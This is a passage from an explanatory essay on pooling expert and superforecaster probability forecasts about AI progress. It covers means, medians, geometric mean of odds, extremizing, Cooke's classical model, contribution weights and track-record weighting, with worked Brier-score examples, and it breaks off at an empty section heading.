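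The platforms were very well calibrated overall, which did not surprise Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected that calibration is a poor standard because uninformative forecasts can also be perfectly calibrated. In Satopää and colleagues' terms, such forecasts have no bias and no information. The study addresses part of this objection. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's term, and accuracy then improved mainly because participants became better at telling which events would happen.

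According to the same report, the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. Despite the crowd's overestimates on technology, AI benchmark scores rose faster than experts and superforecasters expected.

Both findings can be true. Technology is a much wider category than AI, and questions on these platforms are often about whether a particular event, such as a product launch, will happen by a deadline. A crowd can be too confident that a company will meet its launch date and still underestimate how good the product will be. The bias on technology also resembles that of the tournament's untrained amateurs, who overestimated how often the status quo would change. The bias is therefore doubtful evidence about experts or superforecasters, whom the study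 did not examine separately.

The size of such biases also depends on timing. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration on Kalshi varied with the subject, the time remaining, and the combination of the two. A correction based on technology contracts that close next week may therefore be wrong for a question about AI in 2030.

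## Averaging the two groups

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, and in the XPT it removed many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecasts. A gain that large would move a typical participant from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was less than a fifth of that, so combining forecasts mattered much more for accuracy than which group the forecasters came from.

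That gain was measured across 38 questions on several subjects. Averaging does not correct an error that most of the panel makes, as with the forecasts for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams. We can treat the actual score as a yes-or-no event that happened, to which the experts had given a 25% probability and the superforecasters 7.2%. The table shows three ways of combining the two forecasts, and how each would have scored if the event had not happened.

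| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Brier score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| Superforecasters alone | 7.2% | 0.861 | 0.005 |
| Mean | 16.1% | 0.704 | 0.026 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.9% | 0.742 | 0.019 |
| Extremized (the same odds, squared) | 2.5% | 0.950 | 0.001 |

All three combinations did worse than the experts alone, and extremizing did worse than either group. If the event had not happened, the order would have been reversed. This example shows the effect of each method when both forecasts are too low, but one question isn't enough to tell which method is best in general.

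### The mean

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number. It comes with a guarantee that follows from a little algebra. Let pᵢ be each forecast, p̄ their mean and o the outcome (1 or 0). Each forecaster's error then has two parts:

pᵢ − o = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − o)

Squaring this and averaging over the forecasters gives the average of each squared part, plus a cross term that contains the average of pᵢ − p̄. That average is zero, because the forecasts above the mean exactly balance those below it. Rearranging gives:

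squared error of the mean = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the forecasts' average squared distance from their mean. On MMLU, the two squared errors average 0.712. Each forecast is 0.089 from the mean, so the spread is 0.089², or 0.008, and the mean's squared error is 0.712 − 0.008 = 0.704.

The mean forecast never has a worse Brier score than its forecasters have on average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on an AI system that averages several of its own forecasts, points out that the mean can still do worse than an individual forecast. On a single yes-or-no question, it always does worse than the best forecaster unless they all agree, because every forecast is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't.

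The mean can beat both groups only over several questions, when each group is closer on some of them. Suppose two events happen, and one group gave them 90% and 50% while the other gave them 50% and 90%. Each group has an average Brier score of 0.13, but the mean is 70% both times and scores 0.09. The experts were closer on all four of the XPT's AI questions. If we treat all four outcomes as yes-or-no events, the experts' average score is 0.58, the superforecasters' is 0.82 and the mean's is 0.69.

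Averaging can help more with forecasts of a quantity, because they can fall on either side of the answer. In the XPT, the two groups' median forecasts for the cost of green hydrogen were $4.50 and $3.50 per kilogram. If the cost had been $4, the mean would have been exactly right even though each group was off by $0.50. The actual cost was $7.50, so the mean was $3.50 too low.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the mean is the correct probability when each forecast is right for a different case and only one of the cases applies. Suppose 25% was the right probability if AI progress sped up after 2022, 7.2% was right if it did not, and the two cases were equally likely. The overall probability was then 16.1%. Some disagreements about AI may be of this kind, with each group confident about a different trend.

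The mean's main weakness is that noise pulls it toward 50%. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster makes the odds four times too high and says 98.7%, and another makes them four times too low and says 82.6%. Their mean is 90.7%, because a forecast can be at most 5 points too high but much more than that too low.

Satopää and colleagues estimate that, in the intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015, averaging untrained individuals' forecasts lowered their Brier scores by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised them by 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. Trimming, which removes the most extreme forecasts before averaging, can nearly eliminate the added bias. Trimming made almost no difference for superforecasters, who make few wild forecasts.

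### The median

The median is the middle forecast, or the mean of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. With only two forecasts, it is the same as the mean, which is why it has no row in the table. In a larger panel, it keeps a few careless or extreme answers from moving the result much. If one of 30 forecasters types 90% instead of 9%, the mean rises by 2.7 percentage points and the median barely moves.

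Evidence is mixed on whether the choice between median and mean matters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the two on sets of 30 forecasts from forecasting tournaments and found that the median generally did better. But the Philadelphia Fed's *Battle of the Forecasts* (2021) generally found no difference for unemployment, growth or inflation in the bank's long-running survey of professional economists. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, the median of ten of the system's forecasts scored 0.1138 and the mean 0.1140. The median probably helps most when some panelists are careless, and little when all are professionals or copies of one program.

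The median's resistance to outliers becomes a weakness when the outlying forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score and say 5%, 7%, 8%, 10% and 90%. The median is 8%, and it would still be 8% if the last person had said 11%. If that person had just read about a new model that does far better on the test, the median would leave out the most useful information on the panel. The mean, 24%, would at least reflect it. This could easily happen with AI benchmarks, where the announcement of a single model, such as Minerva or o3, has overturned forecasts.

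### The geometric mean of odds

Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). Pooling n forecasts means multiplying their odds, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. The experts' 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and the superforecasters' 7.2% is about 1 to 12.9. The square root of 3 × 12.9 is about 6.2, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 6.2, a probability of 13.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer.

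This method corrects the pull toward 50%. In the example where one group's odds were four times too high and the other's were four times too low, the errors cancel and the pooled forecast is 95%. Satopää and colleagues tested a similar method that averages forecasts on a similarly stretched scale. It reduced noise but barely changed the forecasters' bias or information, and they recommend it over the mean, the median and the trimmed mean.

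The geometric mean of odds was modestly more accurate than the mean or median when Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, scored several methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. With every forecaster counting equally, the mean had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130 (lower is better).

Unlike the mean, it has no guarantee under the Brier score. On MMLU it scored 0.742, while the two groups' own scores average 0.712, so picking one of the groups at random would have been better on average. (Under the logarithmic score, both methods always do at least as well as the average forecaster.)

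The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to probabilities near zero, which matters most for questions about catastrophes. Experts and superforecasters were at least as far apart as 18% and 0.5% on the extreme effects of faster AI research. The mean of those two forecasts is 9.3%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the superforecasters had said 0.05% instead, the mean would fall only to 9%, but the geometric mean would fall to 1%.

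If superforecasters can tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 0.05%, the arithmetic mean loses information by nearly ignoring the difference. If they just mean "very unlikely" by either number, the geometric mean makes the result depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of decimal places. The second case seems more likely for events without precedent, because nobody has been able to check forecasts that small against outcomes.

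A forecast of exactly 0% is the extreme case because it makes the whole product zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining language models' forecasts, sets the combined forecast to 0% whenever any forecast is 0% and none is 100%. Satopää and colleagues instead changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% before pooling. This is safer for a large panel, but 1% may be far too high for questions about rare catastrophes.

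### Extremizing

Each method so far gives an answer somewhere between the lowest forecast and the highest. Extremizing can go outside that range. The usual version raises the pooled odds to a power d:

extremized odds = (geometric mean of odds)ᵈ

A power of 1 leaves the average unchanged. With two forecasters, a power of 2 is the same as multiplying their odds together. For MMLU, that gives odds of about 1 to 39, or 2.5%, although neither group's forecast was below 7.2%.

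The average of two forecasts can be too close to 50% when the forecasters know different things. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example in which someone will flip a coin tomorrow, and its chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see one earlier flip land heads, and each correctly raises the probability of heads tomorrow from 1/2 to 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should stay at 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have twice as much evidence between them, and the pooled forecast should be 3/4, higher than either expert's.

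Squaring the odds would give 4 to 1, or 80%, which is too high even when the experts saw different flips. Both flips came from the same coin, so the information they provide partly overlaps. According to Tammet and colleagues, multiplying the odds is exactly right when both forecasts are well calibrated, both start from the same prior probability, and the evidence behind them is independent given the outcome. Forecasts about AI are unlikely to meet the last condition.

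*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the pull toward 50% as another reason to extremize. This reason applies to the mean, but not to the median and arguably not to the geometric mean of odds. The argument from separate information applies to all three, because careful people hedge against what they don't know and few allow for what the rest of the panel knows.

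#### When it has helped

Extremizing has helped most with amateurs who work alone. Satopää and colleagues tested a method that usually extremizes, by an amount that depends on the size of the panel and how much its members disagree. For untrained individuals, it was the most accurate of the statistical methods that need no record of past forecasts. For superforecasters, who shared information in teams, the differences between methods were small and not statistically significant. For panels made up almost entirely of ordinary teammates, it did worse than averaging on the stretched scale, because it treated some of their noise as separate information.

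In the theoretical models of *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the right amount of extremizing (making the average forecast more extreme) shrinks as forecasters' information overlaps more, and in more cases the average should be made less extreme instead.

The choice of power also has some theoretical support. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) assume that each additional expert's information adds less than the last one's, and look for the method that does best in the worst case. For a large panel, that method moves the average away from the starting probability by a factor of about 1.73. They derived this factor for estimates of quantities, and Sevilla applied it to odds. On his Metaculus questions it improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.130 to 0.126, though he had not tuned the factor to the data, as some earlier studies had.

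Sevilla got a larger gain by changing the starting point. Raising odds to a power moves a forecast away from 50%, but only 36% of the Metaculus questions had resolved as "yes". Extremizing away from 36% improved the score to 0.120. Sevilla knew the 36% figure only in hindsight, so a forecaster at the time would probably have gained less. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) also defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the average outcome.

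#### The starting point on AI questions

For MMLU, the starting point decides whether extremizing raises the forecast or lowers it. The score could have fallen in many ranges, so 50% was never a sensible probability for someone who knew nothing. Suppose that 10% was. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for multiplying odds from a starting probability π:

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π)/π

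With π at 50%, the result is the 2.5% in the table. With π at 10%, the result is 18.9%, which scores 0.658 and beats the mean. Any π below 13.9% would have pushed the forecast up, and any π above that would have pushed it down. The 10% is invented, and most questions about AI have no long record of similar questions from which to take a better figure.

One of the comments on Sevilla's post suggests a way around this. Generalists trained in calibration would forecast first, without much research, and their average would be the starting point for extremizing the experts' forecasts. If we use the superforecasters' 7.2% as the starting point, with a factor of 1.73, the experts' 25% becomes 49%, by far the best forecast of the MMLU score. But the XPT's superforecasters were free to do research, and the method works only if the experts' error is being too close to the generalists. For the price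 of hydrogen, it would have given $2.77, which is further off than either group's forecast.

Agreement between experts and generalists is a poor reason to extremize forecasts about AI. On the Millennium Prize question for 2030, LEAP's two medians were almost identical, at 20.4% and 20.5%. Multiplying the odds gives a probability of 6.2%, which would be reasonable if each group had found its own evidence against a solution. But both had access to the same base rate and public news, and AI has since apparently solved one of the problems. When the two groups are likely to share an error, it is better not to extremize unless there is a well-founded starting point and good reason to think they hold different information.

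### Giving each group an equal say

To combine the two groups' forecasts, one can put all the individuals into a single pool, or pool each group separately and then average the two results. A single pool gives the larger group more weight.

If the forecasts of LEAP's 339 experts averaged 25% and those of its 60 superforecasters averaged 7.2%, the mean of all 399 forecasts would be 22.3%. If the group sizes were swapped, it would be 9.9%. Averaging the two group means gives 16.1% in both cases. The larger group also largely determines the median of the whole panel. Even if every superforecaster gave a lower probability than every expert, the median would be the 140th lowest of the 339 expert forecasts, at about the experts' 41st percentile instead of their 50th.

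The mix of experts and generalists on a panel often reflects who answered the invitation rather than how much each group knows. Pooling forecasts within each group before combining the two keeps group size from determining each group's weight. This also makes sense if members of a group tend to make the same mistakes, because the hundredth expert then adds little to the first ten.

Giving each group equal weight is still a choice of weights, and a bad one when a group is tiny. If three superforecasters and 300 experts answer, a mistake by one superforecaster moves the result as much as the same mistake by 100 experts. It also doesn't make sense to give half the weight to people with no relevant skill. LEAP's 1,400 members of the public are a third group, and equal weighting would give them a third of the total weight.

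### How many of each to recruit

A larger panel reduces noise, but the benefit runs out quickly when its members' errors are correlated. Let v be the variance of each forecaster's error and r the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The variance of an average of n forecasts is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

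As n grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the variance approaches rv. Adding more forecasters of the same kind cannot reduce the variance below rv.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, applied this formula to the Philadelphia Fed's survey, using forecasts from 1968 to 2023. At the shortest horizon, the correlation was about 0.80 for growth forecasts and 0.58 for inflation forecasts. Averaging five economists' forecasts cut the mean squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation, and averaging fifteen cut it by only 18% and 39%. They conclude that five to ten representative forecasters provide most of the benefit. If AI experts resemble economists in this respect, the average of LEAP's 339 experts is barely less noisy than an average of 20 of them would be, although a large panel is still useful for comparing subgroups.

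The best mix of experts and generalists depends on the size of the panel. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) studied panels with different types of forecaster, where errors are more similar within a type than between types. In a small panel, the more accurate type should be in the majority. In a large one, the majority should be the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance, because averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones.

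A numerical example with invented inputs shows the switch. Each expert has an error variance of 1, and the correlation between two experts' errors is 0.6, perhaps because they read the same papers. Each generalist has a higher error variance, 1.4, but the correlation between two generalists' errors is only 0.3. The covariance between an expert's error and a generalist's is 0.3. The table gives the error variance of each panel's plain average.

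| Panel size | All experts | All generalists | Best panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 (one expert) |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.75 (one of each) |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 (2 experts, 1 generalist) |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.58 (2 of each) |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.54 (2 experts, 3 generalists) |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 (4 experts, 6 generalists) |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.39 (29% experts) |

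If a panel has to be all experts or all generalists, experts do better in panels of up to three people and generalists do better in panels of four or more. A mixed panel beats both at every size above one, and a well-chosen mix of four people does better than any number of experts alone. With these inputs, replacing some of a panel's experts with generalists would help much more than adding experts.

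Other inputs could reverse the answer. Superforecasters' errors may be more alike than experts' errors, since superforecasters learn the same methods and often start from the same base rates. LEAP's experts disagreed a lot on the Millennium Prize question, but their errors could still be highly correlated, because their forecasts could all be too low by different amounts. Too few AI questions have resolved to measure the correlations.

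The formula also leaves out bias, because Diebold and colleagues assume that forecasters' errors average zero over time. A biased group can still be worth including if the other group is biased in the opposite direction. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015) allow for biased members and find that, in large groups, diversity can make up for lower accuracy at a constant rate. But averaging cannot remove a bias that both groups share, whatever the panel's size or mix. If every forecaster in the example is too low by one unit on average, every mean squared error in the table rises by 1. Going from one expert to an unlimited panel with the best mix would then reduce the error from 2 to 1.39, a cut of about 31% instead of 61%.

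## Weighting forecasters by their track record

A plain average gives accurate and inaccurate forecasters equal weight. If they have records of scored forecasts, the more accurate ones can get more weight. Choosing superforecasters is an extreme form of this. Colson and Cooke (2017) note in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that picking the top 2% amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. Less extreme methods give weight to more of the panel, but all of them need enough past forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

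### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in 1988, lets analysts weight experts without waiting for a track record to build up. Analysts ask each expert calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will. The experts' results on these questions determine how much weight their other forecasts get. Public bodies have used the method on subjects from ice sheets to foodborne disease. In the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 that Colson and Cooke examined, panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 calibration questions.

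Experts usually give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers fall in the four intervals. Let N be the number of questions, sᵢ the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ the share expected there. The distance between the two is then

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is a p-value, the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. (It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) Here are two experts' results on ten questions:

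| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

Expert A has the best possible score on ten questions. Expert B's forecasts were too low, since four of the ten answers were above B's 95th percentile.

Experts could protect their calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, analysts take the range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and widen it by 10%. They then measure how much more concentrated each expert's forecast is than a flat distribution over that range:

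information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the fraction of the range that lies in interval i. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. Expert A, whose quantiles are 20, 40 and 60, has an information score of 0.56. Expert B, whose quantiles are 35, 40 and 45, has a score of 1.76.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If these information scores are typical of the two experts, A's product is 0.46 and B's is 0.01, so A gets 98% of the weight even though B is three times as informative. Calibration nearly always dominates the weights because it varies much more than information does. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

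Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Analysts choose the cut-off that makes the pooled forecast do best on the calibration questions. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove B.

The pooled forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles is easier but can produce very poor forecasts. If one expert is nearly sure that a benchmark score will be between 10 and 20, and another that it will be between 80 and 90, averaging their quantiles gives a range of 45 to 55, which both consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that averaging quantiles produced badly calibrated forecasts in 18 of the 33 studies, mostly because the forecasts were overconfident.

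### Tests of the classical model

The weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the questions used to set the weights, but this is weak evidence because the weights were chosen using the answers. To test the method on other questions, Colson and Cooke used 80% of each panel's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pooled forecast, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted forecasts did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Their combined score for calibration and information was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights.

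The gain from weighting came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat worse calibrated. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

Other researchers found less benefit. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, tested the weights on it, and found that the weights did better in only nine of 14 studies. Lin and Cheng used the same method on larger sets of studies, and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 but none in a set of 40. Cooke replied that removing one question biases the test. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both get the same weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's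 weight. The pooled forecast for the removed toss is then 68% for heads and only 32% for tails, the actual result.

Cooke is right that this test always shifts weight toward whoever got the missing question wrong. But in his example, a single toss moved the weights from 1:1 to 4:1, which shows how unstable they are. On a fresh toss of a fair coin, a forecast of 68% has an expected logarithmic score of −0.76, which is worse than the −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Unstable weights therefore do make forecasts worse, though by less than Clemen's test suggests.

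The weights also helped more when the panel had at least one good expert. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, the typical advantage was a factor of 1.54, compared with 1.14 in the others.

### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure skill by asking how much worse the crowd would do without a given person:

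contribution = average of (crowd's Brier score without the person − crowd's Brier score with the person)

Each person's contribution is averaged over the questions they answered. Budescu and Chen's draft, *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, has an example. Nine people give an event a 20% chance, and a tenth gives it 70%. The tenth forecast raises the average to 25%, so if the event happens, the crowd's Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.56. A forecast of 70% is not especially accurate, but it earns credit because the others were further off. Someone who agrees with the crowd gets no credit, even when the crowd is right. The method drops everyone with a negative average contribution and weights the rest in proportion to theirs.

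Budescu and Chen tested this on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten questions on a public website. The weights for each event came from the other 103. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, the Brier scores were as follows:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Plain average of the positive contributors | 0.135 |
| Plain average of all 420 | 0.163 |
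| Weights by past accuracy, top 220 only | 0.199 |
| Weights by past accuracy, all 420 | 0.227 |

Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than weighting everyone equally. Budescu and Chen think this is because forecasters tend to be right or wrong together, so ordinary scores don't separate them well. The volunteers also chose their own questions, and some may have earned good scores by choosing easy ones. Contributions avoid this problem because they compare people on the same questions.

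In a stricter test, contribution weights based only on earlier events beat the plain average on 71 of 90 later events. The benefit depended on the subject. When each subject had its own weights, the Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.075 for military events but worsened from 0.163 to 0.214 for the 16 economic events.

Budescu and Chen also studied professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank from 1999 to 2011. Contribution weights improved the inflation forecasts. For growth, both the weighted and the unweighted forecasts did worse than treating every range of outcomes as equally likely, so the economists had little knowledge that any weighting could use.

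The same economists forecast both inflation and growth, which gives a rare measure of how far skill carries over between subjects. About 27% were positive contributors on both, 32% were negative on both, and 41% were positive on only one. If skill at the two were unrelated, about half would have had matching results. Only slightly more did, at 59%, even though inflation and growth are much more closely related than geopolitics and AI.

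### Averaging the best few

A simpler method is to rank forecasters by past accuracy and take a plain average of the top few. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) tested this with groups of three to six on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by economists. These groups, which the researchers later called select crowds, nearly always beat the person with the best record and often beat the average of all the forecasters.

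Relying on the forecaster with the best record is risky because luck plays a large part in any ranking. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists whom the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed on the second half of 2005. For the next half-year, he ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation. Forming a select crowd only requires identifying some of the better forecasters, and averaging even three to five people removes much of their individual error.

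Budescu and Chen found the same pattern in the inflation forecasts. A plain average of the six best contributors did better than a contribution-weighted average of all the positive contributors, but averages of fewer than three did worse than the average of everyone. They identified six as the best size in hindsight, so it may not be the best elsewhere. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, the method suits panels of perhaps 30 to 100 people. LEAP has enough forecasters, with 60 superforecasters and 339 experts, but their records on resolved AI questions are still short.

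### Two sources with correlated errors

In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts of a quantity, given how large and how similar their errors are. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, their method assumes that neither forecast is biased and that the typical size of the errors stays the same over time. If the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the weight on the first forecast is

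w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The other forecast gets a weight of 1 − w₁. The table shows the results when the standard deviation of the errors is 1 for the better source and 1.5 for the weaker one. The better source alone has an error variance of 1.

| Correlation | Weight on the better source | Weight on the weaker source | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
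|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | 124% | −24% | 0.95 | 1.41 |

When the two sources' errors are independent, the weaker source is well worth including. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it adds almost nothing even at its best weight, and an equally weighted average is less accurate than the better source alone. Above a correlation of 0.67, the weaker source's best weight is negative.

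Giving the weaker source a negative weight makes sense if the two sources share an error that affects the weaker one more. The gap between their forecasts then shows the direction of the shared error. Suppose experts forecast a benchmark score of 60 and superforecasters forecast 50. If the experts are the better source and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the combined forecast is 1.24 × 60 − 0.24 × 50, or about 62. This would have moved the forecast in the right direction on the XPT's benchmark questions, where both groups were too low and the superforecasters were lower. On the price of green hydrogen, the same weights would have given about $3.26 per kilogram, further from the actual $7.50 than either group's median.

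### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The formula gives the best weights only if the error sizes and the correlation are known, but in practice forecasters must estimate them from past errors. Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages beat these estimated weights, which Stock and Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the performance of Bates and Granger's weights as poor.

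Estimation error explains much of the puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier work showing that estimated weights can vary so much that they are further from the best weights than equal weights are. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that when the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them adds error and gains almost nothing. But *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) cites growing evidence that the puzzle also appears when the best weights are not equal.

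For two sources, we can calculate how many questions a track record must cover before estimated weights beat equal weights. If the errors are normally distributed and the questions are independent, estimating the weight from n questions by least squares gives a combined forecast whose error variance is, on average, (n − 1)/(n − 2) times the lowest possible. The table shows the number of questions needed when the correlation between the two sources' errors is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the better source's errors is 1.

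| Weaker source's standard deviation | Best weight on the better source | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 86% | 7 |
| 1.2 | 68% | 25 |
| 1.1 | 59% | 85 |

A short record is enough when one source is much better than the other. When they are close, as experts and superforecasters were on the XPT's 38 resolved questions, it takes dozens of independent questions to gain anything. Even in the first row, the weight estimated from ten questions has a standard error of about 26 percentage points, so an analyst could easily get 60% or 110% when the right weight is 86%.

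### Track records on AI questions

A superforecaster's record comes mostly from geopolitics. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, a guide to Cooke's method, Hanea and Nane (2021) recommend calibration questions on the same subject and in the same format as the questions of interest. They see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how two quantities depend on each other. A record of yes-or-no forecasts about elections may therefore be weak evidence of how well someone can give quantiles for a benchmark score.

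Hanea and Nane prefer calibration questions about results that will come out shortly after the survey. For AI, these could include the benchmark scores of models due within weeks, companies' next revenue figures, or the next quarterly survey of how much workers use AI. Past results are less suitable because a machine-learning researcher may remember the scores and anyone can look them up.

Even good calibration questions would have a serious problem, because AI outcomes tend to move together. Cooke's calibration score treats the questions as independent. If one unexpected advance pushed all ten answers up, Expert B's four misses would be one mistake counted four times. Suppose the ten AI questions contain only as much independent evidence as three. Using N = 3 in the formula raises B's calibration score from 0.006 to 0.29 and A's from 0.83 to 0.97, so A's score is about three times B's instead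 of about 140 times. Cooke's software makes a similar adjustment when some experts skip questions, lowering N for everyone to the smallest number that any expert answered. Nobody knows the right N for AI questions, but using the full count would give far too much weight to whoever happened to be right about one surprise.

Luck is an even greater problem in a large panel. If 339 experts guessed at random whether each of four independent benchmark scores would come out above or below the consensus, about 21 would get all four right. If the scores always landed on the same side of the consensus, and each expert made the same guess for all four, about 170 would. Among LEAP's superforecasters, the most optimistic quarter expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most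 accurate forecasters on questions like this and look at their views on other topics. After a period of fast progress, this group will include both people who understood the trend and people who give high forecasts for everything.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested track-record weights on AI questions, or at least none that is easy to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn which kinds of forecaster should get more weight. It describes using track-record weights on long-range questions as an open problem.

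Metaculus has had data that could be used to test this weighting on shorter-term questions. It produced both a plain median and a forecast that gave more weight to people with better records, and it has analyzed its results on AI. However, it also extremized the weighted forecast, so comparing the accuracy of the two would not isolate the effect of the weights.

### Weights by question type

Using one set of weights for all AI questions would probably be a mistake, because neither AI experts nor generalist forecasters have been more accurate on every type of question. Separate weights for each type would account for this, but each set would be based on only part of an already short track record.

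A reasonable compromise is to start with equal weights and move away from them slowly. Bates and Granger suggested something similar, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026): give each source half the weight at first, then shift weight to the one with smaller errors. A simple rule for this is

weight = 50% + [n/(n + k)] × (estimated weight − 50%)

Here n is the number of independent resolved questions of that type, and k is the number needed to move halfway from equal weights to the estimate. If k is zero, the rule uses the estimate alone. A k of about 14 suits someone who thinks the best weight usually lies between 30% and 70%, if the errors are like those in the first row of the table above.

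The next table applies the rule with k = 14. Because there are so few questions, it makes the crude assumption that the more accurate group's estimated weight is 100%.

| Type of question | Record so far | Weight on experts | Weight on superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and contests | Experts closer on four XPT questions, worth one to four independent ones | 53% to 61% | 39% to 47% |
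| Novices' laboratory work | Superforecasters closer in one trial | 47% | 53% |
| Share of working hours | No clear difference on one question | 50% | 50% |
| Catastrophes | No useful scores | 50% | 50% |

The weights stay close to equal because there is so little evidence. The experts' MMLU forecast was 25% and the generalists' was 7.2%. Combining them with these weights gives between 16.7% and 18.1%, compared with 16.1% for the plain mean. Even giving the experts all the weight would raise the forecast only to 25%.

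A good record on other questions can't easily substitute for a record on catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so giving the more accurate participants extra weight would probably change the pooled estimate very little.

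## Weighting forecasters who have no track record

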